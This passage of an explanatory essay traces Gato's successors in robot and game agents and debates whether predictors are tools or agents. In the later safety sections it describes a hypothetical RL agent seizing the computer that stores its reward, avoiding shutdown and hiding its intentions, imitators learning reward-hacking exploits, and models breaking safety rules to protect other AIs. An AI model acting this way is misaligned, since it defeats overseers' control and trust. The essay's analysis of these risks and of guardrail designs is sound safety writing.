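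Meanwhile, a member of the Gato team publicly questioned whether to train everything from scratch. DeepMind had built Flamingo by taking a trained language model with 70 billion parameters, freezing its weights, and adding about 10 billion parameters so that it could process images. This reused an expensive model, whereas Gato had started from random weights. The same researcher suggested describing actions in words instead of assigning them their own numbers, so that an agent could draw on what it had learned from text.

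DeepMind never published a second Gato, and RoboCat, the most similar model, had the same number of parameters. When Google announced its Gemini models in 2023, a LessWrong commenter was highly confident that they were the scaled-up Gato. Gemini processed text, images, audio and video in one network, but Google did not say it was trained on game controls or joint torques. Other teams later added these in models built on Gemini.

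### Starting from a pretrained vision-language model

Google DeepMind's RT-2, from July 2023, made that change in a robot. It started from a model trained on web images and text, then continued training on recordings of a robot arm. RT-2 writes each action as a short string of whole numbers from 0 to 255, which specify the movement of the hand, the gripper and whether to stop. The network therefore controls the arm in much the same way as it answers a question about a picture. Researchers call this type of system a *vision-language-action model*, or VLA.

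In tests with objects, backgrounds and rooms that were absent from the robot data, RT-2 succeeded about 62% of the time, compared with 32% for RT-1, an earlier Google model without this web pretraining. DeepMind also varied the recipe, which shows where the gain came from:

| Parameters | How the model learned | Average success in unfamiliar conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 billion | Robot data only, from random weights | 9% |
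| 5 billion | Web pretraining, then robot data | 42% |
| 5 billion | Web pretraining, then web and robot data together | 44% |
| 55 billion | Web pretraining, then robot data | 52% |
| 55 billion | Web pretraining, then web and robot data together | 63% |

The first two rows differ by 33 points, and the only change is whether the network began with web pretraining. Increasing the network's size elevenfold added 10 to 19 points. So scale helped, but a network more than four times the size of Gato did badly when it was trained on robot recordings alone. Keeping the web data in the training mix also helped the larger model more, perhaps because that model had more to forget.

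Text and captioned images did little for Gato's block stacking, but RT-2's web pretraining was far larger, and its tests required knowledge that the web could supply. A robot told to move a can toward a picture of a particular singer, for example, needs to recognise the singer. Such knowledge was less useful to Gato's arm, which always had to put the red block on the blue one.

Researchers at Stanford and several other institutions released OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model, in June 2024. They built it from an open language model and two image encoders and trained it on 970,000 robot recordings. Over 29 tasks, its success rate was 16.5 percentage points higher than that of RT-2-X, the 55-billion-parameter model trained on pooled robot data. Its developers credit a larger and more carefully cleaned dataset and the pair of image encoders, which together mattered more than RT-2-X's roughly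 eightfold advantage in size.

Large models also had the speed problem that had kept Gato small. Gato's robot arm needed 20 commands a second. The biggest RT-2 produced one to three a second on a cluster of chips in the cloud, and OpenVLA produced about six on a good graphics card. Reed and colleagues had expected better hardware and network designs to raise the limit on model size, but changing what the model outputs did much to ease the speed problem.

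### From action tokens to continuous motion

π0, a model that the robotics company Physical Intelligence introduced in October 2024, outputs up to a second of movement at once. It consists of a vision-language model with about 3 billion parameters and a smaller network of 300 million that produces the motion. One run of the model generates 50 actions, so a robot can carry out up to 50 commands a second even though the model runs far less often.

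The smaller network uses *flow matching*. During training, the program takes a recorded stretch of actions A, draws random noise of the same length, and mixes the two in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

A(τ) = τ · A + (1 − τ) · noise

The network sees this mixture, the value of τ and the robot's observations. It learns to predict the direction from the noise to the real actions:

loss = ‖v(A(τ), τ, observation) − (A − noise)‖²

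Suppose the recorded torque is 0.437 and the noise is −0.563, so the difference is 1. At τ = 0.3 the mixture is −0.263, and the network should still output 1. To act, the program starts from fresh noise and adds a tenth of the network's output, ten times over. In this example it would finish at 0.437, with no rounding to a bin.

The method also works when the expert acts in more than one way. A network that predicts the average action would drive the two-wheeled robot described earlier straight into the obstacle, because the expert went left half the time and right half the time. Flow matching adjusts both wheels together at every step, so one noise sample leads to both wheels turned left and another to both turned right.

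A 2025 follow-up to OpenVLA suggests that continuous numbers explain only part of the newer robot models' success. It raised OpenVLA's average success rate on LIBERO, the set of simulated manipulation tasks that OmniActor also used, from 76.5% to 97.1%. Predicting a chunk of actions in parallel, still as tokens, contributed about 14 points. Switching to continuous values added about 5 more, and extra inputs accounted for the rest. For the continuous version, plain regression worked about as well as flow matching on these tasks.

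In January 2025, Physical Intelligence partly returned to tokens, describing a way to compress a chunk of motion into a few dozen of them, much as an image format compresses a picture. A version of π0 that predicted these tokens matched the original with up to five times less training. But it was slower, taking about 750 milliseconds to generate a second of motion, compared with about 100 for flow matching. The company's next model, π0.5, learned from compressed tokens first and added flow matching later for fast control. Gato's method of treating motion as tokens is therefore used mainly for training.

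### One keyboard and mouse for every game

Gato had a separate set of controls for each environment, so little of what it learned about a control in one game carried over to another. Later game agents receive the screen image and operate a keyboard and mouse, as a person does. Pressing W moves the player forward in most 3D games, so a model that learns this in one game can use it in others.

DeepMind's SIMA, announced in March 2024, worked this way in a range of commercial games. It completed 31% of its tasks, compared with 71% for people. SIMA 2, from November 2025, is built on Gemini and roughly doubled the first version's success rate. DeepMind trained SIMA 2 on human play with descriptions written partly by people and partly by Gemini. It can then practise in a new game without further human demonstrations, while Gemini sets the tasks and estimates how well each attempt went.

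ByteDance's Game-TARS, published in October 2025, applies the same interface on a larger scale. It trained on more than 500 billion tokens of gameplay and other material, about as many as Gato processed, but it started from a pretrained vision-language model. ByteDance reported that it succeeded about twice as often as the previous best model on open-ended Minecraft tasks, and that it came close to the performance of new human players in web-based 3D games it had not trained on. Reed and colleagues had found no such ability when they prompted Gato in new environments.

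Game-TARS also addresses a familiar weakness of imitation. Players often hold a key down for many frames, so a model can get a low loss by repeating its last action, much like the arm that never left its starting position in Cowling's tests. Training gives each further repetition less weight in the loss, so changes of action count for more.

### Predicting the video as well as the action

Gato was not trained to predict images, and experiments with JAT and RoboCat later suggested that this was a mistake. By 2026, predicting future observations had become the basis of a class of robot models. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* traces these models back to VLAs and to RL agents that learned a compact model of their surroundings. In its account, models that generated video and actions came next, followed by single systems that do both.

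In *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (2026), such a model takes the history and an instruction and outputs a joint probability of the next video frames and actions.

A joint probability can be split into two parts:

P(video, actions) = P(video) · P(actions | video)

The first part is predicting what a successful attempt would look like, and a model can learn much of that from ordinary video without recorded motor commands. The second is working out which movements would produce that video, which is easier and needs fewer robot recordings. World action models do not have to compute the two parts separately, but the split shows why the video sites that Reed and colleagues mentioned could be useful.

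*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) introduces DreamZero, one of the first large models of this kind. DreamZero uses flow matching to generate video and actions together, so it doesn't need the finite list of image tokens that Gato lacked. It generates a short stretch of future frames and the matching actions, which the robot carries out. The program then replaces the predicted frames in the model's memory with real camera images, so that errors in the predicted video don't build up from one stretch to the next.

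Nvidia reported that its DreamZero model generalised to new tasks and surroundings more than twice as well as the best VLAs in tests on real robots. DreamZero has 14 billion parameters, about twelve times as many as Gato. After much optimisation, Nvidia got it to run about seven times a second.

Generating video to move an arm takes a lot of computation, and designers disagree about whether it has to happen while the robot works. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) defines a world action model as a policy that couples its actions with predicted observations at run time, though the predictions can stay inside the network. *DreamTrajectory* (2026) uses the term more loosely and includes GigaWorld-Policy, which predicts video during training and can then output actions alone. DreamTrajectory's own method predicts the path resulting from each candidate action, rather than video,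 and compares it with the path a VLA had planned. This is closer to the search in Trajectory Transformer than anything in Gato was.

### Adding trial and error

GEA, which Apple researchers published in December 2024, is the closest thing to a remake of Gato with newer methods. It uses one set of weights for robot arms, video games, navigation and phone screens. The researchers fine-tuned a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters on 2.2 million recorded runs, then trained it with online RL in several of the simulators, where it practised and learned from rewards.

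GEA picked up objects in unfamiliar simulated homes 83% of the time. In Procgen, a group of games whose levels change with every attempt, it reached 44% of the expert score, well above earlier specialist models. The researchers concluded that both the RL stage and the mix of domains were important. Compared with Gato, GEA did better on Meta-World but was within a few points on Atari and BabyAI. Atari remained a problem even though GEA had a better starting point and six times as many parameters.

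Language-model agents, which work by writing text, running programs and operating computers, now rely heavily on RL. In a simple form of it, the model attempts the same task several times and a program checks the results. Training then minimises

loss = − Σ (rᵢ − r̄) · log P(attempt i)

where rᵢ is the reward for attempt i and r̄ is the average reward. Suppose a model tries four times to fix a software bug and one fix passes the tests. The average reward is 0.25, so the successful attempt gets a weight of 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Training makes the tokens in the successful attempt more likely and those in the failures less likely. If every weight were 1 and the attempts came from an expert's records, this would be Gato's loss. The network and its output are unchanged. What differs is that the model produces its own training data and the result decides how each attempt counts.

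OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, released in January 2025, combined a vision-language model with RL. It completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of everyday computer work, compared with 72.4% for people. By September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached 61.4% on a revised version of the test, and scores have continued to rise. The LessWrong forecaster had worried that training would require month-long recordings of experts. RL removes that need, provided that a program or another model can evaluate the finished work.

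Robot developers have begun to do the same. Physical Intelligence's π*0.6, from November 2025, is trained on its own attempts at tasks on real robots, with people stepping in to correct some mistakes. A second network estimates whether each action made success more or less likely than expected, and the model receives that estimate as an input. At run time, the input is set to the value for better-than-expected actions. The method descends from Decision Transformer's return token, but uses a rating of each action instead of the whole game's score, which should make luck less of a problem. The company reported that this more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks, which included making espresso and folding laundry.

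### How the forecasts fared

The LessWrong predictions were about a model that never appeared, so one can only compare them with what came in its place:

| Forecast in 2022 | Probability given | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody builds a Gato 100 times larger by the same method | 95% | No laboratory has published one |
| A second Gato has 5 to 50 billion parameters | 75% | There was no second Gato, but OpenVLA, GEA and DreamZero all fall in this range |
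| It brings no significant new algorithms | 75% | The successors changed the starting weights, the outputs and often the loss |
| It trains on a broader set of tasks | 90% | RoboCat narrowed the range, while GEA and the game agents broadened it in different directions |
| It shows transfer on most tasks | 70% | Later models showed transfer between related robots, with weaker evidence for distant tasks |

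The forecaster who expected data to be the obstacle gave the right answer and the best explanation. Developers found other sources of data, including web pages, human gameplay, people steering robot arms, and the model's own practice, and relied much less on recordings of specialist RL agents. The commenter who looked two years ahead was also right about a good deal, but the predicted abilities arrived in separate systems. In July 2024, for example, DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together reached silver-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad using RL and formal proofs, one medal grade above the commenter's prediction.

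Much of Gato's method is still in use. Most of its successors are transformers that take in images, text and actions as one sequence, use the same weights for many tasks, and learn first by imitation. But training from scratch on a mix of everything in one run has disappeared. RT-2's 9% is the clearest evidence against that approach, at least with the amount of robot data available in 2023. Written instructions became practical once the network had learned language properly, and they have mostly replaced demonstrations in the prompt.

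Whether this supports de Freitas depends on what he meant by "scale". His list included memory, new kinds of data and learning from live experience, and progress has come from all three. If he meant that Gato only needed to be bigger, nobody tested that. Hassabis, who had spoken of scaling Gato massively, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2024 (*Demis Hassabis*) that better predictive models were necessary for AGI but probably not sufficient. They also discussed adding search, planning and the kind of training DeepMind had used for its game-playing programs.

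Marcus (2025) claimed vindication in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, writing that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI after investments of about half a trillion dollars. Near the end of that year, he wrote in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead* that leading researchers had finally come to agree with him. He was right that developers would need more than larger imitators, as the history of Gato's successors shows. His broader claim, that massive data could not substitute for intelligence, has held up less well. Models have continued to improve quickly, and the researchers behind the fingerprint test later found that GPT-4 matched the average person on it when prompted to reason step by step.

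Marcus's proposed remedy has not been what worked, either. He wanted AI to borrow from the study of human cognition, and he has named symbolic reasoning, causality and world models as the way forward. Of these, only world models have a clear place in the robot systems described here, and DreamZero's world model came from training a network on a very large amount of video.

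## What Gato showed about whether predictors are tools or agents

DeepMind trained Gato only to predict recorded text and actions, and the trained model could stack blocks. This makes Gato a clearer case for the old dispute over whether predictors are tools or agents than most of its successors, which added something to imitation, such as reinforcement learning or predictions of future video.

The argument that such a predictor is an agent runs as follows:

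1. A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action, given what has happened so far.
2. A network that learns to predict an agent's recorded actions learns, approximately, that agent's policy.
3. When a program draws actions from the network's output and carries them out, the whole system acts.
4. Prediction therefore produces an agent, provided that the data come from agents and a program executes the output.

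### Checking the steps

The definition of a policy is very broad. A coin flipped to choose between two buttons has a policy, and so does a thermostat. Having a policy is therefore no evidence of agency in any sense that should cause concern.

The claim that a predictor learns an agent's policy needs a qualification, because Gato's data came from many agents. With unlimited data, a network that minimises Gato's loss learns

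P(action | history) = Σₖ P(expert k | history) · πₖ(action | history)

where πₖ is the policy of expert k. This is a blend of all the experts, weighted by how likely each one is to have produced the history so far. With the mixed store of expert and lazy games, for example, the model matches neither player at the first red lamp, and it settles into one player's habits only when the context shows whose game it is continuing. The training objective alone doesn't give the model an aim, then. The data contain many aims, and the context selects one.

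The copy is also reliable only in situations close to the recorded ones, and the model can drift away from those through self-delusion or small errors. Still, Gato's scores show that the copy was usually good enough.

The network only outputs probabilities, and a separate program carries out the actions. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always keep calculating and executing apart, and Gato supports his view, because without that program the same weights would only produce forecasts. In practice, though, a person could not approve each movement of the robot arm, because a stacking attempt takes 400 steps in 20 seconds and Gato gives no indication of what any movement would lead to. A person could at best watch the arm and stop it.

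The argument is mostly sound up to the claim that the system acts. Whether acting makes it an agent depends on what "agent" means.

### Four meanings of "agent"

People who disagreed in 2022 about whether Gato was an agent often meant different things by the word. An agent can be a system that acts in a closed loop, so that its actions change what it observes next. It can also be a system that keeps pursuing a goal when circumstances change, one that plans, or one that chooses its own tasks. A system can have some of these abilities without others. For example, a thermostat acts in a closed loop but doesn't plan, and Google Maps can plan a route without driving the car.

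Gato acts in a closed loop, like a thermostat, but has a far wider range of possible actions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call that range a system's *affordances* and count it as one of three "pillars of agency", alongside intelligence and goal-directedness. They consider a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal.

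One test for a goal is to change the circumstances and see whether the system reaches the same result by different means. Gato does fairly well when only the layout changes. The blocks start each stacking attempt in new random positions, so a fixed sequence of movements would fail, yet Gato succeeded about half the time with shapes it had not trained on. It adapts much less well when the task changes. Reed and colleagues had to fine-tune it on 500 demonstrations before it could do the blue-on-green task. Gato's sequences also leave out rewards, so if someone rewired the two-button machine mid-game, Gato would keep pressing as before.

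Reed and colleagues also took the network's internal values halfway through its 24 layers, averaged them over short stretches of play, and compared 100 episodes from each of 11 tasks. Episodes of the same task clustered together, and the cart-and-pole task, which they had held out of training, appeared next to a related one. The network evidently encodes which kind of task it is doing. This is not very surprising, given how different the inputs look, and it doesn't show that the network represents the outcome the task is meant to achieve.

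Gato does not choose its own tasks. A person selects the environment and usually a demonstration. The critic who compared Gato to a drive full of specialists thought this was decisive, arguing that prompting it amounts to picking a file from the drive. For a new task, the critic added, a person still has to fine-tune Gato, whereas even a weak general intelligence would know how to fine-tune itself. This describes Gato accurately but sets a high bar for agency. The RL agents that Gato copied did not choose their tasks either, and a hired driver doesn't choose the destination. A system can also do harm while carrying out tasks that people give it.

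Another sceptic, writing on the Alignment Forum as a devil's advocate, saw no evidence that Gato was an agent "in a strict sense". They expected any generalisation to come from good internal representations of images and other inputs rather than a general core of strategy or planning, and suspected that most of the Gato team would agree. If "strict" means planning or setting one's own goals, nothing in the published results contradicts this. But a robot arm that reliably builds a stack from any starting layout is an agent in the weaker senses, which are enough to raise safety questions.

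### The dispute over planning

In the week of Gato's release, LessWrong users argued sharply over whether it could plan. One said that Gato "just" does mimicry and could not take a task, simulate what various actions would lead to, and use the results to extend its abilities. Another asked why a transformer trained to predict tokens could not do this, and suggested that it might already have learned to through a great deal of one-step prediction.

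The sceptic contrasted Gato with Dreamer, an RL agent that learns a model of its surroundings and practises inside that model. Gato generates no training data for itself, and its weights stay fixed when it runs. The defender replied that language models with fixed weights can still learn from their context, and that Gato had trained on sets of related tasks that encourage such learning. The sceptic answered that with a context window of about a thousand tokens, Gato would soon forget what it had learned this way.

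The exchange mixes planning with learning from context, and Gato might do one without the other. Reed and colleagues' tests support the sceptic on learning from context, since adding demonstrations to the prompt did not significantly improve performance in new environments. On planning, the defender's argument fits Trajectory Transformer better than Gato, because Gato predicts one step at a time and is trained almost entirely to predict the expert's actions rather than what happens next. The network may learn something about consequences if that helps it predict the expert's action, but training never tests that knowledge directly.

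Gato's Sokoban results are probably the best evidence that it plans internally. Researchers introduced the game as a planning problem because one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Gato averaged 68% of the expert score, but we can't tell from the score whether it looked ahead inside its layers or recognised patterns from recorded games. Any looking ahead would have to fit into a single pass through the network for each move, since Gato doesn't write out intermediate steps.

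The sceptic expected Gato's method to improve steadily with more tasks and a larger network, but thought most of the added intelligence would lie in the new demonstrations rather than in the algorithm. Systems that could experiment and plan would later overtake it, the sceptic thought, by using strategies that an imitator can simulate only very inefficiently.

### What pursuing many goals would require

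A theorem from DeepMind bears on this dispute. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) cite Gato as an example of a system that handles many tasks without an explicit model of its environment. They prove that, under certain assumptions, such a system could not become truly general without a model of its environment.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the meaning of "world model" "surprisingly ambiguous", since researchers apply the term to video generators, learned simulators and several other things. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an estimate of how likely each next state is, given the current state and the action.

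Their proof shows how an outsider could extract that estimate by giving an agent goals and watching what it does. Suppose that pulling a lever turns a lamp green 70% of the time, but the outsider doesn't know this. The agent can meet its goal either by pressing left and then getting at most r green lamps in ten pulls, or by pressing right and then getting more than r. When r is 6, pressing right succeeds 65% of the time. When r is 7, pressing left succeeds 62% of the time. A competent agent therefore switches from right to left as r rises from 6 to 7. From that switch alone, the outsider can infer that a pull turns the lamp green between about 65% and 74% of the time.

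In general, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where p is the true probability, n is the number of stages in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. An agent with a δ of 0.1 succeeds at least 90% as often as the best one. If p is 0.5 and the goals have up to 101 stages, the error is at most 0.075. The longer the goals an agent can handle, the more accurate the model that its policy must contain.

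Richens and colleagues also prove that no procedure could recover the probabilities from the choices of an agent that is competent only at goals it can reach in one step. They tested the extraction method on a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

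The theorem does not show that Gato had a world model, because it covers agents that can achieve many different goals in the same environment, and Gato usually learned one goal per environment. BabyAI and Meta-World come closest, since one body has to carry out many tasks there, but Gato trained on those tasks individually. The theorem does imply that a more capable successor, if it could follow any instruction about the blocks, including new ones with many stages, would have to learn a good estimate of how blocks behave, even if its loss never rewarded it for predicting them.

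Two of the assumptions fit Gato badly. The agent has to see the complete state of its environment and always act the same way in the same situation, whereas Gato sees camera images and samples its actions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For a randomised agent with the figures above, the error bound rises from 0.075 to about 0.12. A randomised general agent must therefore still contain a world model, though the extracted model is less precise. Cifuentes also shows that the result holds for agents competent at a much smaller set of goals.

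Neither result settles the planning dispute. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

Their work does make the distinction between tools and agents look less sharp for general systems. They point out that any two of a goal, a world model and a policy can help determine the third. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, while their method recovers the world model from a policy and a goal. Karnofsky's tool is roughly a world model whose user supplies the goal. Giving it a fixed goal and running it in a loop would turn it into an agent, and someone who queried a sufficiently general agent in the right way could recover the knowledge a tool needs.

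### Where Gato's agency came from

The main objection to counting Gato as a predictor that became an agent is that it copied its agency from RL agents, which had already learned by trial and error how to win at Pong and stay upright. A network trained with the same loss on weather records would forecast the weather. Gato is therefore consistent with Ngo's expectation that agency "won't arise without selection for it", because the selection had happened before Gato's training began.

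Bengio and colleagues do not regard a classifier trained with the ordinary logarithmic penalty as goal-directed, because the penalty only rewards accuracy. In their view, a classifier that artificially gives one class twice the weight of another does have a preference. Gato's loss is the ordinary penalty, but DeepMind first filtered low-scoring episodes out of the training data, which favours some outcomes over others much as the double weight does. By their standard, Gato acquired a preference for high scores through the choice of data.

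Defenders of the argument can accept all this and reply that the source of the behavior makes no difference to whoever deploys the model. The robot arm makes the same movements whether its controller discovered or imitated them, and a person in its path is in the same danger. The objection would also apply to language models, which people had often regarded as tools, because their training text comes from people, who have goals. Bengio and colleagues make the same connection when they write that "by imitating humans an LLM is imitating agents".

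The objection is right that prediction doesn't create goals by itself, so Gato is no reason to expect goals to appear in a model trained on data that contains none. The reply is also right that a developer can't tell how a system will behave just from knowing that it was trained only to predict. The developer also needs to know what the system predicts and what happens to its output. For example, the same Gato weights that control a robot arm can also caption a photograph, in which case a person reads the caption and decides what to do with it.

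### Imitators compared with reward maximisers

An imitator may still be safer than a system that maximises reward. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the danger of reward with a bear cub that learns tricks in exchange for fish. When it grows into a grizzly, it can just take the fish. Similarly, a capable RL agent might work out that its rewards are numbers stored in a computer and that it would get the most reward by taking control of that computer. It would then have reasons to avoid being switched off and to hide its intentions until it could succeed.

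Gato has no reason to seize control of the computer that keeps score. It gives an action a high probability if an expert would probably have taken it, and none of the experts ever seized control of that computer. A better imitator of the same experts would be even less likely to do it.

This protection depends on the demonstrators, because a model that imitates reward maximisers can learn their exploits without ever receiving a reward. Suppose one of the Atari agents had found a bug that let it collect points forever without playing the game properly. Its episodes would have had the highest returns, so DeepMind's filter would have kept them and Gato would have learned to exploit the bug too.

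Imitating people is also risky. Bengio and colleagues warn that a model of human text learns how people deceive one another and protect themselves, and that a prompt can bring out a character the model's designers did not anticipate. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitated human drives could explain some puzzling behaviour in current models, such as breaking safety rules to protect other AIs, which does not serve the user's goal. Imitation also does not keep a model at human level, because the model can combine the knowledge of many people, work faster than any of them, use search programs and run as thousands of copies.

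For Gato, the comparison clearly favours imitation, since its experts had learned nothing beyond their games and simulators. It is less reassuring for today's leading agents, which first learn to imitate people and then train with RL, because they can acquire problems from both imitation and RL.

### Separate services or one general system

Gato also became part of a debate about what form advanced AI would take. Eric Drexler, an engineer and futurist, had proposed "comprehensive AI services", in which many separate systems each do a limited job and no single system pursues broad goals. Many people consider this safer than building a single general agent.

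A participant on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Gato was slight evidence that AI would develop as separate services rather than a single general system. Gato generally performed no better than specialist systems, and adding unrelated data seemed to make it worse at stacking blocks. Reading a forklift's manual helps a person learn to drive it faster, but training on text had not given Gato a similar benefit. If training on everything brings no benefit, developers have less reason to build one system for everything. The participant still considered a single general system much more likely.

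Branwen drew the opposite conclusion. Earlier attempts to train one network on many tasks had often failed, but Gato, a small and simple network, had learned hundreds without much trouble. Branwen doubted that Gato's results would lead Adept, a start-up that planned to train large transformers on every kind of software, to abandon its plan. A general agent could also serve the many small niches for which nobody would pay to build a specialist. The participant largely agreed that big pretrained models would win, because they can learn from a few examples, but still wondered how much their tasks have in common.

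Most of Gato's successors adapt one large pretrained network, which supports Branwen's view of how developers build models. But the argument for services was about safety as well as economics, and Gato complicates both sides' positions on safety. It may have been a collection of nearly separate skills with no broad goal connecting them, so a single set of weights is not necessarily a single general agent.

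Gato showed how easily separate services can become one system. Once the specialists existed, training a single model on their combined recordings took only a short run and little compute. Branwen's side of the debate noted that the reverse is also possible: developers can fine-tune the general model for a common task, then compress it into a specialist that takes little compute to run. If developers can convert between the two arrangements this easily, services will stay separate only as long as developers want them to.

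### What DeepMind wrote about safety

Reed and colleagues devote about a page of *A Generalist Agent* to the model's wider effects. They describe the tools for reducing harm from generalist agents as "relatively underdeveloped" and call for more research before anyone deploys such systems. They expected Gato to have no immediate effect on society because DeepMind was not offering it to any users.

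Some of the risks Reed and colleagues list come from Gato's ability to act physically. People might treat a robot like a person and keep trusting it when it malfunctions, or someone might use it to do harm. They also worry that skills could carry over to the wrong context, such as fighting learned from arcade games. This was unlikely because Gato transferred so little between distant tasks. It was more likely to use a skill on the wrong task through self-delusion.

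"A Generalist Agent" says that the technical problem of making general AI safe may become harder with systems that control many kinds of body. It recommends research on learning people's preferences, representing uncertainty, and aligning systems with human values, perhaps by extending methods already used for language models. It also warns that even well-intentioned designers might cause harm through unforeseen circumstances or limited oversight.

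Reed and colleagues do not suggest in that discussion that Gato is safer because it only predicts. They call it an agent from the title onward and refer to work on the safety of agents. Gato's makers, at least, did not consider it a tool just because it was trained to predict. But the discussion is brief and general, and they report no experiments on the risks it lists.

### Keeping a predictor from becoming an agent

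Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has since led the most developed attempt to build a powerful predictor that stays a tool. The system, proposed in a 2025 paper, is called *Scientist AI*. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. The system could help researchers or act as a guardrail that blocks another AI's proposed actions when they seem too likely to cause harm.

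Scientist AI differs from Gato mainly in what it predicts. If a person wrote that a bridge is safe, a language model learns that people write such things. Scientist AI would record only that someone made the claim, and would estimate separately whether the bridge is actually safe. On the two-button machine, Gato learns that an expert would press right when the lamp is red. A Scientist AI would treat the expert's press as evidence about the wiring and estimate how likely pressing the right button is to earn a point, which would guide someone's choice only if they wanted points.

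In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) turn this into a formal argument. They require *consequence-invariant* training, in which the effects of the model's answers in the world never influence how it learns. The model trains on a fixed body of data, and nobody selects one version over another because its answers led to better results. Under several assumptions, they prove that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To get harmful actions past the guardrail, the predictor would have to underestimate the harm consistently across many questions. They argue that very few possible predictors would do this and that nothing in training would favor them.

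Gato is a useful test of how much consequence-invariance achieves by itself, because its training came close to meeting that condition. The dataset was fixed, and nothing Gato did in a game or with the robot arm changed its weights. Gato still became a robot controller. Its training lacked the other half of the Scientist AI proposal, because its data recorded actions to continue rather than claims and events to explain, and DeepMind had selected episodes for their high returns. The safety of a Scientist AI would therefore depend heavily on the step that converts raw sources into careful statements about who said what. The 2026 paper lists requirements for that step but does not yet give a finished algorithm.

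Gato also shows that a trained predictor needs little added to it to become an agent. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to reach a goal, carrying out its answers and feeding back the new observations. Gato runs in the same kind of loop, with game screens instead of questions. They propose that the system keep no memory between questions, that guardrails screen its answers, and that laws and security measures deal with misuse. The 2026 proof does not cover misuse, and its guarantees "do not preclude" building the predictor into an agent. If Branwen's economic argument is right, many users would want to do so.

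An agent made in this way would still have an advantage over Gato, whose goals were implicit in 63 million recorded episodes and whichever demonstration was in the prompt. Bengio and colleagues want any goal to appear in separate code that people can read and check, with the predictor estimating the harm of each action before the code carries it out. *AI Safety* gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor forecasts the consequences, and another program compares them with fixed safety limits before it allows the installation.

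A robot arm often has to move too quickly for a guardrail to check the predicted results of each movement first, whereas a software patch can wait for that check. Gato could barely choose the arm's movements fast enough, which left no time to forecast their results. For a physical robot, the guardrail would probably have to approve a whole attempt in advance and leave the individual movements to the controller.
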